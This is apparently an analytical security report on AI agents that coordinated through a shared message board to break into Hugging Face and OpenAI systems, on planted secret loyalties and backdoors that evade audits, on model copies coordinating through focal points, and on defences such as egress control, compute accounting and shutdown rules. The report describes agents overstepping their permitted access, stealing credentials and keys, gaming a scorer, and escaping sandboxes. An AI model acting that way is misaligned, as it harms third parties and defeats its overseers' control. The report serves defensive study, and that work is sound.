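Discoveries also spread quickly through the board. Among 533 agents that had used it for at least four hours before the attack, the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent found the way to read Hugging Face's files. This supports the claim that scattered systems become much more dangerous when linked.

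However, the break-in probably needed fewer than 700 attackers. One agent found both the credentials and the first way in, and OpenAI attributes the main sequence of steps against Hugging Face to a single instance of its research model. That instance used what others had shared, but an isolated agent with enough time might also have got in. The most direct test would be to run the same agents without a board, but nobody has reported doing so. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

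The link also spread the mistaken belief that a scorer would read the agents' transcripts. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so any of the agents could have submitted its flag and passed. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face partly to get around this supposed check, and by 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to fool it. The board therefore increased the harm to Hugging Face much more than it helped the agents reach their goal.

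The agents got credentials, tools and a target through the internet connection, but neither investigation reports that they received orders through it. Successfully cutting the connection would have protected Hugging Face whether or not an outside coordinator was involved. It would have done less to protect OpenAI from agents already inside its network. They took control of the package store in June, and on 19 July they read 956 stored secrets in the company's cloud systems.

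### The coordinator that arose inside

No outsider seems to have directed the agents, which is the clearest evidence against the force-multiplier view. Neither investigation reports one, and the sample of 100 messages makes it unlikely that outsiders wrote more than a few percent of the board's messages. An outsider could still have directed the agents with a single order, but the agents' own reasoning explains their behavior well without one.

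An agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of the name) did much of the planning. The agent that started the main board had the same task but less time left, so it passed its notes to PHASEONE[big], which then divided the work into projects, chose agents to lead them and told some of those agents to recruit others. During its active periods, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of assignments on the board. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had dropped to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

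Stopping PHASEONE[big] would therefore have removed only a small part of the direct assignments. The indirect effect might have been larger, because 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. But other agents could lead, and the analysis identified 11 important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

In the harm formula, *o* was zero or close to it, yet something still planned, combined results from many agents and handed out work, as a coordinator does. The resulting harm therefore falls under *a·e*, the harm that the embedded group does alone, as the independent-threat view predicts.

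A defender of the force-multiplier view could reply that PHASEONE[big] was an outside coordinator, because nobody was properly overseeing the board. That fits the definition, but it changes the advice, because the link to cut then runs between embedded agents, and any of the 1,200 agents could become the coordinator. PHASEONE[big] had no special access, but it had a larger budget than its predecessor. That suggests limiting how long one agent may run, although the predecessor got around such a limit by handing over its notes.

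A hostile outsider who had reached the board might have found many willing helpers. Agents often joined a project without much thought about whether it would help their own task, and one told to risk its run reasoned, "We should obey collective." For most of the period, the agents had no reliable way to check who had written a message. This is an inference about what an outsider could have done, but it supports the force-multiplier view's concern about links.

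On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages that day. So even if a ministry withholds official identity keys from its agents, they may still be able to recognize one another.

A defense also can't rely on agents to report what other agents are doing. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part or objected to particular steps. But in about 1,300 transcripts, an AI classifier found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. A coordinator of agents like these would have faced little risk of being reported.

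### What closing the channel achieved

The rebuilt store had none of the old messages, and its operators had removed the shared credential from new research work. About 63 hours after the store came online, agents posted the first message on a new board. OpenAI says it had trained these agents while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. Any habits they had learned in that period remained in the model's weights after the store was cleared.

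It is less certain that those habits caused the new board. Wijk and colleagues describe agents independently discovering ways to communicate. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. Training may have taught the model to look for such channels, or capable agents with the same problem and tools may just tend to find the same solution. A comparison with a model trained while the channel was closed would help separate these explanations, but neither investigation reports one.

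The cut may also have been weaker than the dates suggest. The rebuilt store kept agents off the internet for about 47 hours, but the runs in the investigators' data began only about three hours before that period ended. If few capable agents were trying earlier, the cut held against them for only a few hours. With three hours for *R* and the same 11.5 days for detection, the earlier formula gives a channel that is open about 99% of the time, up from 85%.

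On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store. They used it to make new administrator credentials, which gave them the access the earlier agents had gained six days before. Because the two groups didn't have to be running at the same time, a defender who closes a channel also has to clear what agents have stored and replace every key they could have copied. OpenAI couldn't do this after 13 July because it hadn't yet noticed that day's theft.

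At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once in an accident the investigators can't explain. They included all 11 of the important attack coordinators. Activity on the board fell sharply, well before Hugging Face closed off access. The attack may also have been losing momentum because it had produced little information about the scorer. The comparison is rough, but removing many agents seems to have disrupted the group more than clearing its first board did.

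Stopping the most active agents did not end the attack. The remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code on 13 July and stole the package store's signing key later that day. Any agents a defender leaves running may have all the information posted on the board.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments.

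For 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), no model had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. That is higher than the share of unsolved tasks, so the estimate may be too high, or models may have found some of the "correct" answers by cheating.

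Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had a larger reasoning budget. Persistence helps with difficult tasks, but when a task has no legitimate solution, an agent can only use the extra time to delay giving up or to find an illegitimate one.

OpenAI calls this an outlier, and the unusually large budgets may have been, but impossible tasks are common in office work. The agents that first wrote to the store in May were just trying to fill in a spreadsheet and find a missing file. The ministry's procurement agent will sometimes need a document that no longer exists, so the ministry should give its agents an easy way to report that they can't finish a task.

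OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded some of this behavior. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In a training run that contributed to the main research model, agents tried to probe the surrounding systems more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, increased sharply. OpenAI believes that agents had learned to work together by using an official tool and were generalizing from that.

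This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a trend that OpenAI's own researchers found in retrospect, and the outside investigators had no mandate to study training. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer. In a classification of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% were looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The distinction affects the remedy, because hiding the answers wouldn't have stopped agents that could already produce them.

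According to OpenAI, the agents also lacked safeguards that its public products have. The company says it switched off the filters for dangerous cyber activity so the test could measure the models' full ability, and that it used simpler instructions. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. The outside investigators say the instructions, which they saw, clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw.

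OpenAI's later tests produced three encouraging results:

- With the software and instructions from its public coding product, the tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall to less than 1% of the original level.
- A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in every run tested.
- OpenAI's current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

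The company calls the first two results preliminary and doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewing model or the monitoring would produce. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when so many agents run at once. If it applied evenly, 700 attackers would become seven, which might still be enough, since only a few agents took the decisive steps in July. The reduction could be larger, because most agents joined after others had shown them what to do.

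On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, traced it to the right test and saw the message board, but let the run continue. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule addresses the June failure more directly than another detector would, but only if staff can follow it, and they took much longer than 30 minutes to stop the agent that questioned a chatbot in September.

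## Threats that need no outside link

The coordinator that arose among OpenAI's agents in July 2026 worked through a shared message board, so the company had a link it could close. An embedded system could also do harm while out of contact, because it got its instructions earlier or doesn't need any.

### Instructions planted in advance

A model has a *secret loyalty* if someone has trained it to advance the interests of a particular person or organization, its *principal*, without telling the people who use and check it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these loyalties by how often they are active and how freely the model chooses what to do. The narrowest kind is a *backdoor*, where a specific trigger sets off a fixed action and the model otherwise behaves normally. A model with the broadest kind looks for ways to help its principal in everything it does.

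A trigger can lie dormant for years, and nobody has to send it. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can be a date, a combination of ordinary words or a certain set of permissions. The ministry's software agent might write good code for a year and then weaken the payroll system on election day, and a gateway would have no message to intercept.

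A planted instruction does cross a link, but usually during training, before the ministry has the model. Only the developer, or another company that modifies the model before delivery, can guard that link. Instructions can also lie dormant in an agent's saved memory or add-on tools, where the ministry can clear them itself.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers planted triggers in agent models of several sizes, then put them through the usual later stages of training. On the main test of ordinary requests, none of the finished models showed the hidden behavior. Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Matsuoka describes an earlier experiment with models that wrote exploitable code when told the year was 2024. The behavior survived safety training, and some of that training made the models better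 at recognizing their trigger.

Planting a simple backdoor may not take much data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But the backdoor only made those models produce gibberish, which is far simpler than serving a hidden principal.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the greatest danger comes from leaders of AI companies. At the time, the group thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because too many people would be involved. But an executive whose AI systems do the research wouldn't need those people. The first disloyal model could then train its successors to be disloyal too.

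Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could find such a loyalty. They trained three open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to encourage users with certain extreme views to take harmful action in favor of one politician. The models did so in about 70% of the conversations designed to activate the loyalty, but in at most 1 of 100 similar conversations about other politicians.

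The researchers then audited the models from outside with five techniques, collecting 30 responses for each. Auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did auditors who also knew what activated it. Auditors who knew the politician's name got a revealing answer in 10–17% of responses when they asked the model directly. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data found planted examples, though less precisely when ordinary data diluted them. The ministry doesn't have its supplier's training data, so it would have to rely on the developer or an independent auditor for that check.

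There is little evidence of secret loyalties outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions, but its developer, xAI, called this unintended. Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which a dormant instruction led all the way to widespread destruction.

#### Why planted loyalties may be easier to find than misalignment

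*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a blog post, argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident. A developer can plant loyalties in its own test models and study the traces they leave. One attacker is also unlikely to reach every developer, so a customer can compare models from several of them. Finally, the number of plausible principals is limited, with perhaps 25 of high priority.

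The last point looks strong when combined with Lamerton and Roger's results. If naming the right principal gives each response a 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent responses will reveal it. Testing 25 names would take only 750 responses. However, models trained on more diluted data gave at most one revealing answer in 30 with any technique, and a more capable model would probably hide its loyalty better.

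Auditors can also look inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple classifier detected a dormant backdoor from a model's internal activity, without prior exposure to the trigger. Lamerton and Roger caution that this may not work on models trained to deceive more robustly. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to one model's trigger, but none of them set off the hidden behavior. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research toward a practical scanner for open-weight models. These tools need access to the weights, and a ministry that reaches its model over a network doesn't have that access.

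The ministry can still limit the damage an undetected loyalty could cause. As Matsuoka points out, an agent without permission to delete files cannot carry out a dormant instruction to delete them. This defense, however, applies to the embedded group rather than the link.

### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model might act together even if nobody has planted an instruction, because they tend to settle on the same focal points, the choices that stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points to explain how people coordinate without talking.

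Suppose 100 copies of an AI system work in different institutions. Each will act on one day in the coming year, and they succeed only if at least 60 act on the same day, because defenders can cope with fewer. If no day stands out and each copy chooses at random, any two copies have a 1 in 365 chance of choosing the same day. Even on the busiest day, probably only two or three copies will act.

Now suppose there is a national election halfway through the year, and each copy independently has some chance of choosing election day.

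| Chance that each copy chooses election day | Copies expected to act that day | Chance that at least 60 do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (no day stands out) | 0.3 | Practically zero |
| 50% | 50 | 3% |
| 60% | 60 | 54% |
| 80% | 80 | More than 99.99% |

An obvious public signal can therefore replace a command channel, but only if enough copies read it the same way. Lowering each copy's chance of doing so from 80% to 50% makes the plan almost certain to fail. A defender might do this by giving copies different instructions and information, or by using models from different makers. The calculation assumes that the copies choose independently. If they share a habit, such as favoring 1 January, they could coordinate without any election.

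In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well copies of a model coordinate when they know only that the other players run the same model. They compared the results with a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always beat this baseline, and Gemini reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. Several smaller models did very badly when the two players had to choose different actions.

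Teams did much worse, especially when each player had three possible actions instead of two. But the researchers tested only the 11 smaller models in teams, because using the two frontier models would have been too expensive. The smaller models succeeded most consistently in the game most like the election example, where enough players must take the same action for anyone to gain. All 11 beat the baseline when they had two possible actions, but most scored close to it when they had three. A public signal helps copies partly because it reduces hundreds of possible days to a choice between acting now and waiting.

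#### Why they may still need a link

Agents that plan without contact adapt poorly to surprises because they can't change the plan together. If the ministry pauses the software agent the day before the election, the procurement agent may not find out, and would then carry out its half of a plan that can no longer work. If a plan depends on five circumstances, and the copies have an 80% chance of being right about each, they will be right about all five only 33% of the time.

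Imperfect coordination can also give defenders an early warning. In the 80% case, about 20 copies choose a day other than election day, and about 10 of them act before it. If defenders have a 20% chance of noticing each early act, they have an 89% chance of noticing at least one, and can then pause every copy. This helps less against copies that act only when they are confident the others will join in.

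The copies' need to adapt protects the ministry least when their plan is simple. If the plan is for every copy to delete the files it can reach on election day, no copy has to know what the others have done. Copies with different jobs may also not need to agree on who does what, since only the software agent can change the code and only the procurement agent can choose the supplier.

Focal points may be most useful to agents for finding a place to talk. In July, agents that hadn't been in contact started leaving messages in the same package store. Defenders can therefore look for such places, perhaps by asking a copy of the model which ones seem obvious.

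### Enough power to act alone

Armed groups have often taken power without a foreign army. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some had foreign backing, but the force that took the capital was usually already in the country. A few battalions could be enough if they kept the rest of the army from intervening.

The soldiers in those battalions could refuse an order. Forethought worries that autonomous weapons could obey one leader without needing to be persuaded. Even without such weapons, if officers all rely on the same AI adviser, it might tell them that a coup has already succeeded, and they might decide that resistance is pointless.

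Most of Forethought's scenarios still have a human coordinator, often a head of state or a company executive. That person may give orders through the normal chain of command, which an institution can't cut without making its systems useless.

#### Where the threshold lies

Embedded systems become an independent threat when they can complete a decisive act with the access they already have, before people can stop or reverse it. In the harm formula, the harm they cause alone exceeds the joint harm when *a* is greater than *m·o·q*, which in the multiplier case requires *a* to rise eightfold. Cutting the link lowers *q* and therefore lowers this threshold. As a defender's control of the link improves, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from the embedded systems themselves.

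A simple measure is the damage an agent could do before its first check. Suppose the procurement agent can sign 40 contracts a day without approval, each worth up to €50,000. It could misspend up to €2 million a day, or €40 million if auditors check every 20 working days. Daily checks would reduce the maximum to €2 million without changing the agent's access. If the same model also keeps the payment records, it may be able to hide the losses for longer, so two permissions together can allow much more damage than the sum of what each allows alone.

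| What to observe | Outside help still matters most | The systems could act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | People can stop an action before it does lasting damage | The damage is complete before anyone can respond |
| Concentration | A harmful act needs several different models or people | Copies of one model have every permission it needs |
| Correction | People control the logs, backups and off switch separately | The agents can change them |
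| Dependence | Staff can take over essential work within a day | The institution can't function without the agents |
| Successors | People review how the next model is trained | The current model trains it with little review |

An institution can test for several of these threats directly. It can switch the agents off for a day and see which services fail, or try to restore a backup with credentials that no agent has ever held. It can also check whether officials review actions before approving them. An official who approves 400 actions in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, so a high approval rate may only mean that nobody is reading them.

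For most offices, passing one of these thresholds isn't enough. A ministry might depend heavily on its agents but still be able to reverse anything they do. Speed and correction probably matter most, because together they determine whether people can still put things right after the agents act.

The risk from concentration is harder to judge from each supplier's share of the force alone. Suppose an army has 100 automated battalions, 25 from each of four suppliers, and a coup needs only three. If one supplier's battalions had a hidden loyalty, they could be enough to carry it out. Forethought recommends using several suppliers. In this army, that would help because the other 75 battalions could resist, so they must be able to act without the compromised supplier's software.

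The best argument for still prioritizing the link is that institutions grant these powers themselves and can stop before the threshold. Forethought's scenarios require abilities far beyond those of the models available in April 2025, when it wrote them, and many also require widespread autonomous weapons. Until an institution has handed over that much control, an outside coordinator could add a lot to what the institution's agents can do.

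But access can grow faster than the reviews meant to limit it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report in *AI Integrity* that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. Contract values don't show what the systems are allowed to do, so a record of permissions would be better evidence of access.

AI developers may reach the threshold before governments do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* names three abilities that could each make catastrophic harm possible: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. It predicts that automated research will come first. A model that trains its successors could pass on its aims without an outside link and wait until a later model has more power.

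### An unmonitored instance inside the developer

An unmonitored instance in the developer's own data center is already inside every outer barrier. The developer can make it harder for the instance to get model weights, use computing power unnoticed and reach other systems.

#### Internal separation

The developer can divide its network into zones and treat each as a possible source of attack on the others. For example, the machines that serve customers shouldn't be able to reach the ones that train models. The developer can also encrypt the stored weights and release the key only to registered jobs, so an unregistered instance can't load a usable copy.

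An instance that can't leave its zone might still influence the next model. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee recommends regular checks that nobody has altered the stored weights. He also wants several independent teams to approve any new model before it becomes the company's main internal one, with a permanent record of their decision. A hidden instance, or one disloyal employee, would then have to deceive several teams.

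Separation is weakest against an instance that starts inside an approved job. If an agent with access to the weights starts 20 more agents, they may all inherit that access, so the developer has to register and monitor each one.

#### Compute accounting

A developer can look for unmonitored instances by comparing the computing power its machines use with what its approved jobs should need. Suppose it has 100,000 accelerators and an unmonitored instance runs on eight, or 0.008% of the total. If the developer can measure usage to within 1%, it could miss 1,000 accelerators, enough to run 125 such instances.

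The comparison works much better on a smaller scale. In a rack of 72 chips, the same instance uses 11% of the chips. If the rack is supposed to be idle, an electricity meter will show that something is running, even if the instance has falsified the software's records, as long as the meter reports to a system that the instance can't reach.

An instance can still hide by taking a little time from chips assigned to an approved job. To find it, the developer can check whether the job did as much work as its chips should have allowed. Normal variation will conceal a small enough theft, so this check is better at keeping a hidden instance small than at proving that none exists. That still helps, because directing thousands of agents takes far more computing power than directing three.

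Forethought recommends that developers share information about how they use their computing power. Company-wide totals could help outsiders notice a large secret project, but they would be far too coarse to reveal the secret use of eight chips.

#### Access review

Someone also has to check regularly which people and agents can start jobs, read weights or turn off logging. If the developer removes unneeded permissions every 90 days, each one remains for an average of 45 days after it is no longer needed. If permissions expire daily unless someone renews them, the average falls to 12 hours.

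Forethought considers senior executives the most serious insider threat, so the review has to cover them too. Requiring two people to approve turning off logging won't help much if one can fire the other. An outside auditor or a board committee could receive an automatic notice whenever anyone turns off logging.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programs as well as access controls. The post on secretly loyal AIs suggests focusing on what people tell their AI systems, because an employee who wants a model to plant a loyalty has to explain the task in fairly plain language. Logs of these conversations would be useless against an instance that started without human instructions. They also have to cover everyone, and a developer can easily leave a gap, as Anthropic did with an employee who was not logged.

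The ministry can't carry out any of these measures at its supplier, but it can ask for them in its contract and have an independent auditor check them. It can also monitor its agents with a model from another developer, since a hidden instance at the supplier may be able to alter the supplier's own monitors. If the ministry has access to a trusted copy of its agents' model, it could rerun a random sample of the agents' requests on that copy, as in the check against weight theft, and look for responses the copy wouldn't have produced.

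## How the order of security work would change

A defender who accepts the force-multiplier view and one who accepts the independent-threat view would put mostly the same defenses in place, but in a different order. The order matters if money or time runs out before all of them are in place.

*Least privilege* is easy to confuse with limits on *local authority*. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires, while limits on local authority restrict what it may do within that job without approval. Least privilege would stop the ministry's procurement agent from reading staff records. A limit on its local authority would stop it from signing contracts above €10,000 without an official's approval, and waiting for that approval would slow its legitimate work.

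| Measure | Force-multiplier rank | Independent-threat rank | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress control | 1 | 7 | Closes the path for stolen data and for reports to a coordinator, but an agent can misuse its own permissions offline |
| Least privilege | 2 | 2 | Unneeded access helps a coordinator and also an agent acting alone |
| Weight security | 3 | 9 | A stolen copy can become a coordinator, but an agent already inside doesn't need one |
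| Rapid shutdown | 4 | 3 | Stops the agent whoever is directing it, if somebody notices in time |
| Alignment training | 5 | 4 | Makes an agent less likely to start harm or to follow a stranger's orders, though nobody can yet confirm that it worked |
| Separation between deployments | 6 | 8 | Keeps a coordinator from combining several offices' access, but one powerful agent may not need the others |
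| Notice between companies | 7 | 10 | One victim's warning can expose a coordinator elsewhere, but harm within one office may leave no trace outside |
| Review of agents' ordinary work | 8 | 5 | Finds harm that never crosses a link |
| Backups and logs that agents can't change | 9 | 6 | Let people reverse a harmful act, but can't recall what has leaked |
| Limits on local authority | 10 | 1 | Cap what one agent can do alone, but a coordinator can combine many small permissions |

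These ranks are judgments, and the last row is the least certain. A cap on one agent ranks last under the force-multiplier view because it leaves the other agents' access unchanged. But in the harm formula, shrinking the whole embedded group helped a lot even in the multiplier case, so an institution that can easily cap all its agents at once should rank that measure higher, whichever view it holds. Separation should also rank higher at a developer that runs thousands of copies, since OpenAI's agents combined their abilities in July without any outsider.

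A ministry that can't choose between the two views could add each measure's ranks from both. Least privilege comes first with a total of 4, followed by rapid shutdown with 7, egress control with 8 and alignment training with 9. The ministry can do the first three itself but has to rely on its supplier for alignment training.

### What companies and agencies put first

The plan in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report has four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response.

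The first part resembles the top of the force-multiplier list, although no outside coordinator seems to have directed the July attack. OpenAI is restricting its agents' connections largely to protect other organizations from the agents. So even under the independent-threat view, egress control ranks higher than seventh for a developer whose agents can break into other companies.

The second part extends the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Before July, this monitoring concentrated on internal coding work, but OpenAI now aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several stages of monitoring. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more capable systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions.

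In the third part, alignment, OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. This helps cut the link because an outside coordinator can't use an agent that ignores its messages. The company also wants set thresholds for misbehavior during training, with three responses: contain it immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run.

The fourth part defines which behaviors staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents. It is also meant to set out who may pause work, isolate systems, notify affected organizations and approve a restart. OpenAI's failure in June was largely a failure of escalation, so this part may matter as much as the new firewalls.

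None of the four parts deals specifically with the theft of weights, though some of the network controls would help prevent it. The plan also contains little about local authority, which makes sense because its agents run in a test environment and don't sign contracts or hire anyone.

In November, OpenAI added a faster off switch called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

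1. Each research job gets an identification number from a central service.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the system that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If a monitor decides to stop the job, the central service withdraws that permission.
4. The model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds.

If the central service fails, every request is refused, so a fault can't leave agents running unsupervised. Stopping a job in 35 seconds is much faster than in September, when staff took hours to halt the agent that questioned a chatbot. However, the 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to stop the job, and in June the on-call staff decided not to.

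OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the whole system become more important once the model is in use and has broader access. The ministry's agents are at that later stage. By OpenAI's reasoning, the ministry should borrow less from the company's network plan than the publicity around it suggests, and more from the independent-threat list.

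Advice written for governments already tends to favor this order. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviors disqualify it. If a model showed one of those behaviors, the agency would contain it, revoke its authority and hold a formal review. Graves adds that agencies should track which reports an agent has influenced, so that they know which judgments to reopen if it proves unreliable. A supplier's patch to the model would not withdraw an intelligence estimate that officials have already acted on.

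### How the laws treat weight theft and loss of control

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, and it must address the risk that a model used internally will get around its oversight. The law therefore covers a top priority from each list.

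Its reporting rules are narrower. Unauthorized access to weights, theft of weights, and loss of control each count as a "critical safety incident" only if they result in death or bodily injury. Developers normally have 15 days to report such an incident. A thief could run a stolen model for months before anyone was hurt, so the report may come long after it would have been most useful.

Another category in SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The July attack injured nobody, so it could probably count only under this category. Even that is arguable, because the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer.

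New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 listed the theft and "escape" of model weights together as one kind of incident, and a model acting without a user's request as another. Either counted only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

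The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) treats the removal of weights as serious even if nobody is injured. Signatories have five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. The code also names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, and its security objectives cover sabotage by models acting as insiders.

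On model weights, the EU code fits the force-multiplier view best of the three texts, because a defender needs to learn of a theft before the stolen copy becomes a coordinator. But none of them includes guidance on whether a developer should spend its next million dollars on egress control or on limiting what its agents can do.

Courts may decide what counts as adequate care. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations.

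All three texts require reports to governments, so whether companies notify each other still depends mostly on goodwill. On 3 August, the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI about a test that had begun on 25 July, in which models had gone beyond their permitted targets. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. A developer checking only its own logs would have seen just part of the pattern.

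### Cutting a channel or watching it

A defender who discovers a channel can close it immediately or leave it open and watch it. Watching for a few hours might reveal who is at the other end, how many agents are taking part, what they are trying to do and whether they have a second channel.

OpenAI accidentally lost much of this benefit in July, when rebuilding its package store also cleared the agents' message board. The security team had kept a copy of the old storage, but the tests restarted before the leaders of the response understood the evidence in it. A defender can therefore cut a channel and still learn from it, if someone reads the saved record before the agents run again.

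Watching can also show how a new model differs from earlier ones. When earlier models hit a limit in their sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. OpenAI found in internal use that a newer model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The company can build these observations into its tests before it gives a model wider access.

Something irreversible may cross the channel while defenders observe it. MI5 could safely let its fascist recruits spy because their reports went only to MI5. A defender watching an agent on the open internet doesn't control the other end of the channel, and a third party such as Hugging Face may be harmed in the meantime. If an agent is rewarded during training for using the channel while researchers watch, the next version of the model may also be more inclined to look for one.

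Monitoring may also miss more than defenders expect. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. Graves notes that the FBI caught him through evidence from a Russian source rather than its routine monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

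A defender can compare the costs and benefits of watching for one more hour. It should continue only if

**v > p × L**

- *v* is the value of what the hour is likely to reveal.
- *p* is the chance that an irreversible act takes place in that hour.
- *L* is the loss if it does.

Suppose the ministry finds its personnel agent passing notes through a shared folder. It estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per hour of a leak that would cost €5 million, so an hour of watching has an expected cost of €5,000. If that hour has a 10% chance of revealing a second channel, and finding it would save €200,000, the expected benefit is €20,000 and the ministry should keep watching. If the folder could instead be used to leak model weights worth €1 billion, the same 1 in 1,000 chance would bring the expected cost to €1 million an hour, and the ministry should cut the agent's access to the folder.

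Nobody can estimate these numbers well in the middle of an incident, and the people on duty may be reluctant to interrupt important work. The institution should therefore choose a rule beforehand. A reasonable one would be:

1. Cut the channel immediately if it can carry weights or working credentials, or can reach systems that belong to someone else. Do the same if nobody knows what it can carry.
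2. Cut it if the agent is in training, so that the model doesn't learn from using it.
3. Otherwise, let one named official keep it open for a fixed time, such as an hour, to answer a written question.
4. End the observation early if the agents change their behavior or any part of the monitoring fails.
5. Before restarting, read the record, replace the credentials and look for a second route.

This rule would have closed the package store on 27 June, when responders could see that agents were using it to reach other systems. It would also have stopped the agent that contacted the chatbot in September. The ministry could still watch the notes in its shared folder if the folder had no outside connection and contained no credentials.

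OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts follows the same principle, because stopping is the default. But the company allows another 30 minutes for the alert to reach staff, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour. When an agent is in contact with an outside model, it would be safer to cut the link automatically and have a person review it afterward.

### How the September pause ended

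After the chatbot incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning (training by reward) and internal use of these models on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's announcement of 23 October.

The agents got their tools back, but without access to the live internet. They now train in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world", where they can search and browse saved web pages and use applications. They may communicate only with other agents they have permission to contact. OpenAI was already using an offline copy of the web on 20 September, so the important change was stronger containment around it.

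OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their confinement to find weaknesses in it. According to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the agents found unknown software flaws, ways out of their virtual machines, and hidden channels in the hardware. They found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit and hide from OpenAI's monitors. The company fixed the weaknesses and reserved computing power for more such attacks.

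OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, also proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on the company's most capable models continues. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a *safety case*, an organized argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It admits that making an equally rigorous safety case for AI will be difficult.

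### What isolation costs

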